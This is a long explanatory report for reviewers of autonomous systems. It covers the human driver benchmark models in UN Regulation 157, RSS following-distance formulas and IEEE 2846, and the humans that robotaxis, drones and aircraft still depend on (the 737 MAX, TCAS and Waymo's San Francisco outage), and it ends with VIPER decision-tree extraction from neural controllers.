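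An invented cut-in shows how much the choice matters. An automated car is traveling at 20 meters per second (72 km/h). Another car, 24 meters ahead in the next lane and going half as fast, starts moving sideways into its lane at 1 meter per second. Under the first model, the automated car begins braking after about 1.5 seconds, when the gap is 8.75 meters. It needs about 9.5 meters to match the other car's speed, so it hits that car at a relative speed of 12 km/h, and the crash is classed as "unpreventable". Under the fuzzy model, it begins braking after 0.75 seconds, with 16.5 meters left. Even at 4 meters per second squared, it needs about 14 meters, so the crash is classed as preventable.

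The regulation also has a separate rule for cut-ins. Slides presented at SIP-adus, a Japanese research program on automated driving, give it as a formula. Once the other car is 30 centimeters inside the lane, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

u ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where u is the difference in speed. In other words, the system gets 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 meters per second squared. In the example, if the cars are 1.8 meters wide and the lanes 3.5 meters, the other car is 30 centimeters inside the lane after 1.15 seconds. The time to collision is then 1.25 seconds and the limit is 1.18, so this rule requires the automated car to avoid the crash that the first model excuses. It is reasonable to expect a computer to react faster than a person. But an assessor who looked only at the first model would get the wrong answer.

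### Testing the model drivers on real cut-ins

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) compared both models with real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver braked in time. They reconstructed the cars' movements and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

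| | First model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins where it reacted | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Braked later than the driver | 27 of 34 | 10 of 38 or fewer |
| Typical difference from the driver (median) | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 cut-ins would have ended in a crash, so the first model failed in one in eight of the cases that needed a response. The real drivers were probably not exceptional. Two-thirds were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average, or slightly below, than to competent and careful. A careful driver should have done better still. The sample is small and American, and it leaves out distracted drivers and the few cut-ins that ended in a crash. But the model crashed in three cases where ordinary people didn't, which is enough to show that it isn't a reliable minimum.

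The fuzzy model has the opposite fault. In five cases it braked more than 2 seconds before the driver did, and once it reacted to a car that was still two lanes away. A regulation that used it as the benchmark could require more than any human can do. A regulator may well want that from a machine, but should then say so instead of attributing the performance to a human driver.

An earlier paper, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), had found the fuzzy model the most suitable of four when compared with real traffic. The traffic data came from ordinary motorway driving, which contains few emergencies. The researchers had also designed the fuzzy model themselves, and the European Commission's research center, where it was developed, had already submitted it to the UN group working on the regulation in June 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs'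 *UN Regulation No. 157*. It isn't unusual for designers to test their own model, but it makes an outside test like that of Olleja and colleagues more valuable.

The scenarios also contain choices. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) took 362 cut-ins filmed by drones above German motorways and ran each at ten starting distances. They then replaced the recorded movements with simplified ones like those in the regulation, such as a car cutting in at constant speed. This changed which cases the models passed, and the size of the change depended on the model and the criterion for failure. They note that the regulation gives no reason for simplifying the movements this way. A reviewer therefore has to check the numbers that describe the other car as well as those in the driver model.

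### Where the driver's numbers came from

A figure such as 0.774 g looks like a measurement, and some of the first model's values are measurements. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) report in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* that Japanese experts based them on emergency braking experiments with trained drivers. However, as Olleja and colleagues point out, the regulation gives neither sources nor reasons for the values, so a reader has to find these in a Japanese carmakers' publication. The fuzzy model's values of 4, 6 and 7 meters per second squared (the last is the assumed maximum braking of the other car) are round numbers, which suggests that somebody chose them, perhaps with data in mind.

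Even accurate measurements can produce a poor model. The first model brakes hard enough but reacts late. Its response depends on how far the other car has moved sideways, not how fast it is moving, and it takes the same 1.15 seconds to react however urgent the situation is. In all three crashes the other car moved across quickly. No experiment on braking could have revealed this problem, because the error is in the point from which the reaction time is counted. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, suggests a definition of a lane change that also includes sideways speed.

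Real drivers also use information that neither model has. They may notice an indicator, a turned head, or a lorry that the car in the next lane is about to catch up with. They can steer as well as brake. By leaving this out, regulators get a test that anyone can repeat. The code for the fuzzy model is public, so two laboratories testing the same cut-in should reach the same verdict, which two expert witnesses might not. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) also used the model in a test campaign to grade avoidable cut-ins by difficulty, which helps testers choose a few demanding cases and doesn't require the model to copy a human faithfully.

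The 01 series of Regulation 157, which dates from January 2023, remains in force. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a UN working party approved a further supplement in September 2026 for a vote in March 2027. The supplement concerns safety management and consultation between authorities and does not change the driver models.

UN Regulation 185, the new regulation for fully automated driving, keeps the competent and careful driver as a standard, but its drafters told the UN forum that it relies more on manufacturers' safety cases and on monitoring than on strict pass marks, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept. A further proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, adds that no single approach is presumed better. The standard is in effect a word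 of judgment again, and each manufacturer will have to choose its own number. This avoids writing a bad model into law, but two manufacturers could use different driver models as their benchmark, and an assessor will have to examine both.

### A safe following distance

In 2017 engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a method called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, acknowledges that "being careful" is open to interpretation and that its meaning changes as courts decide cases. It also argues that nobody could drive if they prepared for the worst that every other driver might do. People make reasonable assumptions instead, and RSS turns a set of these into formulas. Its five rules are to keep a safe distance, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on the right of way, to be careful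 where the view is blocked, and to avoid a crash if that can be done safely.

The safe distance is the easiest rule to follow in detail. One car is behind another, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The calculation has three parts:

1. During its response time ρ, the rear car has not yet reacted and may even be speeding up, at a rate a. Starting at speed v, it covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
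2. It then brakes at a rate of at least b and covers up to (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b before it stops.
3. Meanwhile the front car, starting at speed w and braking at no more than c, covers at least w² ÷ 2c.

The rear car must not travel further than the front car plus the gap between them, so the minimum gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2c,

or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second. The rear car takes 1 second to respond and may accelerate at 2 meters per second squared during that time. The front car brakes at 8 meters per second squared. The rear car covers 21 meters before it brakes and reaches 22 meters per second. If it then brakes at 4 meters per second squared, it needs another 60.5 meters to stop, while the front car stops in 25. The gap must therefore be 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 meters.

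| Assumptions | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 56.5 meters |
| Front car brakes at 6 instead of 8 m/s² | 48.2 meters |
| Rear car doesn't accelerate while responding | 45.0 meters |
| Rear car responds in 0.5 seconds instead of 1 | 40.4 meters |
| Rear car brakes at 6 instead of 4 m/s² | 36.3 meters |

Assuming that the rear car brakes harder cuts the minimum gap by more than a third, from 56.5 to 36.3 meters. Shorter gaps appeal to developers because they let more cars use the road and discourage other drivers from cutting in. If every car is 5 meters long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,170 cars an hour with the longer gap and about 1,740 with the shorter one.

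The shorter gap is safe only if the braking assumption is true. Suppose a car keeps a gap of 36.3 meters because its developer assumed braking of 6 meters per second squared, but a worn tire or a wet patch limits braking to 4. If the car in front makes its emergency stop, the rear car will hit it at about 46 km/h, even though the software kept the required distance throughout.

### What the proof covers

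RSS lets engineers prove that a car which follows the rule won't run into the one in front. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that they can treat each vehicle as a black box, without knowing how its software works, and impose a contract on it: if the gap is at least d, a specified response will avoid a collision. According to *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), the same arrangement lets the car accelerate or brake freely within its limits while the gap is safe, but requires it to make the specified response within the response time once the gap is too short.

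The proof also assumes that nothing will stop the front car faster than its own brakes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) gives the example of a comet that strikes the road, in which case the rear car would not be responsible for the crash. A more likely example is a front car that runs into a stationary lorry, which also stops it faster than its brakes could. RSS can therefore show that a car was not to blame for a crash, which is different from showing that no crash will happen.

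A human driver varies the gap for reasons that the formula leaves out. Someone who can see brake lights three cars ahead may slow down early, and someone with a lorry close behind may leave extra room to brake gently. But people are also inconsistent, and many drive too close when they are late. After a crash, investigators can use the recorded speeds and distances to calculate whether the car kept the distance RSS requires, which they couldn't do with an instruction to "be careful".

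The formula's values are partly measured and partly negotiated. Track tests can establish how hard a car can brake. But b is the braking that the car must apply when necessary, so it also depends on which road conditions the developer plans for and how violently passengers may be thrown forward. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) states openly that the parameters set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness" and that developers can tune them to what a society expects. This is fair, but it means the proof can be equally valid in two cities where the cars keep very different distances.

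A reviewer can also work backward through the formula to find the assumptions behind an existing rule. The original version of Regulation 157 required a gap of 26.7 meters at 60 km/h, according to the legal database Lexploria. With the response time and other values from the example, RSS would require 43.9 meters if the rear car brakes at 4 meters per second squared, or 29.3 meters at 6. A gap of 26.7 meters would be enough only if the rear car braked at about 6.6 or more. The regulation's drafters may instead have assumed a faster response, which would be reasonable for a computer, and the reviewer can ask them which assumption they made.

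### A list of assumptions without the values

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out the minimum that developers of models like RSS must assume about what other road users might reasonably do in a range of scenarios. IEEE (2022) lists it as active. It applies equally to any such model. It doesn't cover errors in perception or prediction, so a car could satisfy the standard and still fail to notice the vehicle in front. The standard explicitly does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

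The 2022 edition is current, with an amendment, 2846a, that adds scenarios and types of road user. IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces that the draft amendment has been approved and that a formal reissue is planned for the summer. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, came out in April 2025. According to IEEE, it covers how to choose the relevant scenarios, how to update assumptions as a scenario develops, and how to find and validate values for them. The guide matters because a standard can require an assumption about how hard the front car will brake without specifying whether to use 6 or 8.

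In May 2026, the committee's voting members were eight companies: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators sometimes attended as observers. The companies know a great deal about traffic, but some of them also have to work under the result, so a reviewer should treat the list as an industry agreement on the minimum. Leaving the values open prevents the companies from negotiating a braking rate that is convenient for everyone, but it also means that a reviewer can learn very little from a statement of compliance until the developer supplies the numbers.

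For each number, the reviewer should ask what data it is based on, what conditions the data come from, and who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. If the developer's figure of 6 meters per second squared comes from data on new tires and dry asphalt, the reviewer should then ask what the car does in the rain.

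## Finding the people an autonomous system still relies on

A reviewer can question a braking rate because it appears in a formula. Assumptions about people are harder to find, since the people often don't appear in the mission model. The model's diagram ends at "land" or "stop and request help", and someone outside it then has to act. To find that person, a reviewer can trace each system output until it reaches someone.

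### Following each output to a person

The procedure has four steps:

1. List every exception, alert, question and fallback in the mission model, including what happens when a time limit runs out.
2. Find out who receives each one, by role and by shift. "Operations" is not a good enough answer for three o'clock on a Sunday morning.
3. Ask what that person has to notice, know and do, and by when.
4. Remove the person, on paper or in a simulator, and check which safety claims fail.

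The table applies the first three steps to the invented drone that carries blood between two hospitals.

| What the drone does | Who receives it | What that person must notice, know and do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers and asks "Landing pad clear?" | The dispatcher | See the question, find out whether the pad is free, and answer | Within 4 minutes, before the drone has to divert |
| Sends a "motor hot" alert | A technician | Know whether the heat means a failing bearing, and ground the drone if so | Before the next takeoff |
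| Loses radio contact and lands in a field | Probably a farmer | Realize that the battery could catch fire, keep people away and call someone | Within minutes |
| Delivers the blood and logs "mission complete" | A nurse | Notice the delivery and refrigerate it | Within 30 minutes |

The farmer never agreed to do anything, and the company has no way to train him. The nurse is also easy to miss, because nothing has gone wrong and so the mission model contains no alert. Reviewers should therefore trace missions that end normally as well as the exceptions.

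Whether an answer will meet its deadline has to be calculated. Suppose the question takes 10 seconds to reach the dispatcher, who then needs 90 seconds to finish a phone call, 60 to ring the ward and 20 to decide and reply. The answer arrives after 3 minutes, a minute before the deadline. If a second drone sends a question at the same moment, the dispatcher needs another 80 seconds for it, and that answer arrives 20 seconds late.

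Removing people one at a time shows what the system relies on each of them for. Without the dispatcher, the drone diverts and the blood is late, but nobody gets hurt. Without the technician, the claim that the drone flies only with sound motors fails, so the technician is part of the safety argument even if no document mentions one. The result depends on having a full list of claims, because a company that lists only claims about collisions will conclude that it can do without the farmer.

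### Why the leftover work is hard

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the work left to people tends to be difficult. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to operators, often including the worst emergencies. Designers also tend to automate because they consider people unreliable, but then rely on the same people to intervene when the automation fails.

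The people an autonomous system still relies on get less practice than they used to. Manual skills fade without use, and people learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. They also need time to understand its current state. Bainbridge noted that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Watching the automation, much as Uber's operator in Tempe was assigned to do, doesn't keep people ready either, because even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour.

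Bainbridge also pointed out that the first generation of supervisors had learned their skills by doing the work manually, which their successors would not have done. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Her paper is an argument supported by examples from industry. The argument is strongest for a task that comes up once a year and must be done correctly. It applies less to a question someone answers fifty times a day, because that person gets plenty of practice.

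### The pilots Boeing assumed

Aviation has long relied on people as a backup. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) describes current safety assurance as relying on automation to hand authority to a human when there is a safety concern. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk when a manufacturer doesn't test that reliance rigorously enough.

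Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down if either of two sensors measured too steep an angle to the airflow. On both flights, the left sensor gave a false high reading. The pilots could stop or reverse each movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again 5 seconds later.

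Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might activate by mistake. It classed this hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would deal with it. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out what Boeing assumed:

- Pilots would readily recognize the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
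- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column.
- They would follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

Boeing then tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this, so the pilots did not experience the failure's other effects. On the real flights, the captain's column shook to warn of a stall, and the crew got alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

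The three real crews each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. On the Lion Air flight before the first crash, the pilots countered several stabilizer movements before the captain cut power to the stabilizer motor. He switched it back on, saw the problem return, cut it again and landed safely. The next day's crew countered more than 20 movements in about six minutes before the aircraft crashed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the power seems to have been back on about half a minute before impact.

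Boeing's simulator test could not have revealed the problem, because it presented a much clearer signal than the real failure did. Reviewers asking what a person must notice should therefore start from the fault and include everything else it sets off. The NTSB did not try to judge the crews, and its findings don't prove that pilots in a more realistic simulator would have failed, since nobody had run that test.

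The first changes were to the aircraft. By the time the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors, activated only once each time the angle became too steep, and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling on the column. The new design required less of the crew.

In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from certifying, starting two years later, any airliner whose alerting system didn't meet the current standard, which requires that crews be able to understand alerts even when several occur together. In December 2022 it exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings. In August 2024 the FAA issued a broader rule on system safety assessments, which mainly covers combinations of failures, including ones that stay hidden. Manufacturers may still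 count on a pilot to respond, so the quality of the evidence that the pilot will do so matters as much as before.

### Measured against the assumed response

Researchers have compared how pilots respond to collision alerts with the response that designers assumed. Airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells the crew to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. Its designers assumed that pilots would begin to respond within 5 seconds and accelerate at a quarter of gravity until they were climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If TCAS strengthened or reversed its instruction, the designers assumed that pilots would respond in 2.5 seconds.

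James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2007 that only about one pilot in eight in radar recordings from the Boston area responded as quickly and strongly as the designers had assumed. Most of the others moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and nearly a quarter moved in the opposite direction.

An aircraft can gain much less height if its pilots don't respond to TCAS as assumed. Suppose two aircraft are 25 seconds from passing each other when TCAS tells one crew, in level flight, to climb. The crew gain about 460 feet before the aircraft pass if they respond as assumed, but only about 180 feet if they take 10 seconds to react and climb at 750 feet per minute.

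Many weak responses are harmless, because most alerts involve aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. A pilot who can see the other aircraft may also have a good reason to respond weakly. But a risk ratio that assumes the ideal pilot will overstate the protection, so a reviewer should also ask for the ratio calculated with measured responses.

Pilots may also get conflicting instructions. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS alerts directed one crew to descend and the other to climb, but the second crew descended because a controller who didn't know about the alerts had told them to. Tracing the alert only to the pilots would have missed the controller, who also needed to know about it. Some Airbus aircraft can now fly the escape maneuver on autopilot, which removes the delay while pilots react but still leaves the crew to decide whether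 to intervene.

### Credit for a driver who is no longer there

Car manufacturers formally count the driver's help as a safeguard under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. They rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the relevant driving situation occurs and how easily a driver could prevent the harm, which is called *controllability*. Apart from hazards that are trivial to control, there are three controllability classes: hazards that at least 99 percent of drivers could control, those that 90 to 99 percent could, and those that fewer than 90 percent could. Together the ratings determine how rigorously engineers must develop the part, from level A to level D, the strictest.

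Suppose a fault makes a car's steering pull gently to one side on the motorway. The result could be fatal and the situation is common, but almost any driver would correct the pull without thinking, so the steering part needs only level B. If a company puts the same part in a car with no driver and nothing else corrects the pull, the hazard moves to the hardest-to-control class and the part needs level D.

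*Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a pitfall in fitting self-driving equipment to another manufacturer's car. The company that fits it takes over every duty that the original analysis gave to the driver, and if it can't see that analysis, it has to guess what those duties were. The driving software may correct a steering pull better than a person would, but someone has to make that a requirement and test it.

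### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistance agent before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days later, said that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledged that a spike in these requests created a backlog and that the delays added to congestion.

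According to a regulatory filing by Waymo (2026), 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and more than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

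The city's account includes dispatchers and firefighters whom Waymo's mission model is unlikely to show. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported autonomous-vehicle incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers, who were handling about 40 percent more calls than usual, called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters had to move another Waymo on their way to the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

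The city's agencies acknowledge that their records aren't designed to measure the effect of robotaxis and that the power cut caused much of the disruption by itself. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is fair as far as staffing goes, but the cars were also following a design choice. According to Waymo, they wait until an agent deals with the request, and its description gives no time limit. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The mission model's hidden assumption that somebody would answer promptly became less safe to rely on as the fleet grew.

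Removing the agent on paper would have exposed this. Without the agent, the car stays where it is, so the claim that it won't enter an intersection recklessly still holds, but the claim that it won't obstruct an ambulance doesn't. The hotline was a weak backup because the same event overloaded it. At a later hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests had also delayed answers to first responders, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. There had been an earlier warning on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

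Cars can also block each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford's law school, notes that some of the robotaxis were stuck behind others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. An agent who answers one car's question at a time may not see that the order matters.

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo has since changed the system so that it can mark a region as blacked out, and quotes one of its managers as saying that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also triggers an internal alert. These fixes are sensible, but a reviewer should trace them too, asking who receives the alert, who or what marks the region, and how quickly. The cars also now make a decision that Waymo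 once thought worth checking. The 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence that they can make it without help, since people confirmed an unknown number of them.

### How many people does a fleet need?

Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles, each vehicle requests help once every 10 hours, and each request takes a person one minute to handle. The fleet then makes 100 requests an hour, which is 100 minutes of work, or less than two people's full time. If each vehicle requests help every 10 minutes instead, the fleet makes 6,000 requests an hour and needs 100 people.

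Two people aren't enough even on a quiet day, because requests arrive at irregular intervals. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, gives these results for 100 requests an hour.

| People on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 percent | 2 minutes 16 seconds |
| 3 | 30 percent | 13 seconds |
| 4 | 10 percent | 3 seconds |

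A careful company might therefore have 10 people on duty, six times as many as the average workload requires. Now suppose a power cut makes every vehicle stop and wait for help after every 10 minutes of driving. The staff can release 10 vehicles a minute, so in the long run only about 100 vehicles are moving at any time. The other 900 are waiting, and each wait lasts about an hour and a half. More than half the fleet would be waiting within the first 10 minutes.

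This is much worse than what happened in San Francisco, where cars crossed most dark signals without getting stuck. It shows why a staffing level that assumes vehicles will need help at different times can fail when one event affects them all. Adding staff might not be the best remedy. A company can also let vehicles proceed under tighter limits, have them pull over when the queue grows, or withdraw some of them early.

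The average workload doesn't fully explain the San Francisco backlog. Seven thousand crossings over 11 hours is about 11 a minute, so 11 people could have kept up on average even if every crossing had needed a one-minute answer. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty. The requests may have bunched together after 5 p.m., agents may have needed longer to judge a chaotic intersection, or only some agents may have been trained for that question or free to answer it. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or how long agents took to answer them.

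### Who answers the requests

The best information on remote staff comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. Waymo has roughly 70 agents supporting a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. A specially trained team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

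Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, keeps all its remote staff in Texas and Pennsylvania. They work 12-hour shifts and need an American driver's licence and five years' driving history (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo, in a reply the senator published with Interiano's, says its agents in the Philippines hold local licences and learn American road rules. Waymo requires agents to pass a test for each type of request before they handle it live, and to recertify every six months. These tests are probably more relevant than an ordinary licence, which doesn't test whether someone can judge an intersection from a video feed.

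Waymo's reply also contains an example of Bainbridge's problem. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, an agent on the specialist team can prompt it to creep out of the lane at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training. If it is ever needed, the first agent to use it will have to do so correctly with no real-world experience of it.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get remote help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the rate per mile was falling. Outsiders can use Waymo's staffing to calculate only a loose upper limit on how often its cars get help. If all 3,000 cars were driving and every request took a minute, 70 agents could answer one request per car about every 43 minutes. If every request took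 15 seconds, they could answer one per car about every 11 minutes.

The senator's findings also compare average one-way transmission delays, which ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. These delays matter much more for driving a car remotely than for answering a question from a stopped car. A two-minute wait in San Francisco was 480 times as long as Waymo's typical delay from overseas. A reviewer should ask for the longest time between a request and its answer, including time in the queue.

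### "Advice, not control"

The companies reply that remote staff advise vehicles but do not drive them. Waymo's agents respond only when a car requests help, and the car can reject their suggestions. The company says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent responds. Zoox gives a similar account of its robotaxis. Interiano writes that an Aurora truck will carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds to it. Tesla is an exception, since its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

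A remote agent's advice can decide what a car does, even if the agent never steers. In San Francisco, some cars stayed where they were because they got no answer. Advising a car is still different from driving it. A frozen video link won't make a car that brakes and steers for itself hit a cyclist, and an agent who only advises doesn't need a driver's reflexes.

A remote agent's wrong answer can also lead a car to move when it should stay stopped. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but the agent answered "No",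 and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

The car was allowed to reject the agent's advice, but that didn't help here. A car can reject a suggested path if its own sensors detect a cyclist on it, but it is much harder for it to reject the answer to a question it sent because its own assessment was uncertain. Overseas staffing is not the explanation, because the NTSB places the agent in Michigan, although the senator's office had wondered whether the agent had an American licence. A second agent might have caught the mistake, or the car could have waited for the stop arms to fold, whatever the agent answered.

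After the power cut, Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued that regulators should control how robotaxi companies use remote staff (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). California has begun to do so with its April 2026 rules, which set licensing and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Companies must also respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*).

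The rules also require companies to report immobilized vehicles, but according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), this covers only stops in a traffic lane that end with somebody retrieving the vehicle or driving it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks an intersection for ten minutes until an agent answers, and then drives off by itself, doesn't count. Of the 1,593 long stops during the power cut, at most about 64 could have qualified. Another state agency counts stops of two minutes or more, but the companies usually claim that those figures are confidential.

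## Checking decision trees taken from learned controllers

Remote agents and dispatchers supply some of the judgment that a mission model leaves out, and a neural network can too. Engineers train the network to control a machine by trial and error, usually in simulation. The result is millions of numbers, with no rules that anyone can read. Engineers may then fit a decision tree to the network's behavior so that people can inspect or verify it. Nobody chose the tree's conditions one by one, so a reviewer can't ask anyone why they made a drone turn left at 3.7 meters.

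### Replacing the network or describing it

Engineers can install the tree in place of the network, and a proof about the tree is then a proof about the controller. They can also leave the network in control and use the tree to explain it, but then a proof about the tree guarantees nothing about the network.

A decision tree can sometimes provably make the same choice as the original model for every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that produces such a tree from a model made of many trees by merging them into one. Trees fitted to neural networks normally come only with a measured rate of agreement with the network.

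### How VIPER extracts a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that researchers still use for comparison. VIPER needs a trained network and an estimate of the future reward each action would bring in each state, where a state is a set of measurements such as positions and speeds.

1. The network controls the system, and the program records each state and the network's action.
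2. The program weights each state by the value of the best action minus the value of the worst.
3. It draws a sample in which heavily weighted states appear more often, and fits a tree to the sample.
4. The new tree takes control. The program records the states that it gets into and labels each one with the action the network would have chosen.
5. The program adds these states to the collection and returns to step 2. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the best tree.

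The tree has to take control while examples are being recorded, because its small errors lead it into situations the network would have avoided, and it needs examples of how to get out of them. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted about 40,000 small models to networks and got worse results when they recorded only the network's own runs.

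Suppose a drone in open sky can expect a score of 100 if it turns left and 99 if it turns right. The weight is the difference, 1. Beside a radio mast, the wrong turn cuts the expected score from 100 to 0, so the weight is 100 and VIPER trains the tree far more on that situation. But these scores depend on the rewards that the designers set in training. If they set no penalty for flying low over a school, the weights there may be small, and the tree may copy the network less accurately.

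For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) that won every point, as the network had. A tree trained without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. On a harder task, making a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

Bastani and colleagues also fitted a 31-node tree to a simpler game in which a paddle keeps a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in tests, but a logic solver checked every permitted starting position and found a case near the edge of the screen in which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The researchers could fix this by adding a question at the top of the tree or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, the solver proved in about five seconds that the tree never loses,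 provided the ball's vertical speed stays above a set minimum. Lengthening the paddle leaves the software unchanged, so the proof depends on somebody installing the longer paddle.

The original network did not make this mistake. Bastani and colleagues add in a footnote that they can't know whether it makes others. A tree and its network can therefore each have faults that the other lacks.

### From ten steps to two hundred

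VIPER's best-known safety proof concerns cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves to keep a hinged pole upright. A tree with one question and two actions got a perfect score, and the solver proved that it would keep the pole up for ten steps, which is a fifth of a second in the usual version of the task.

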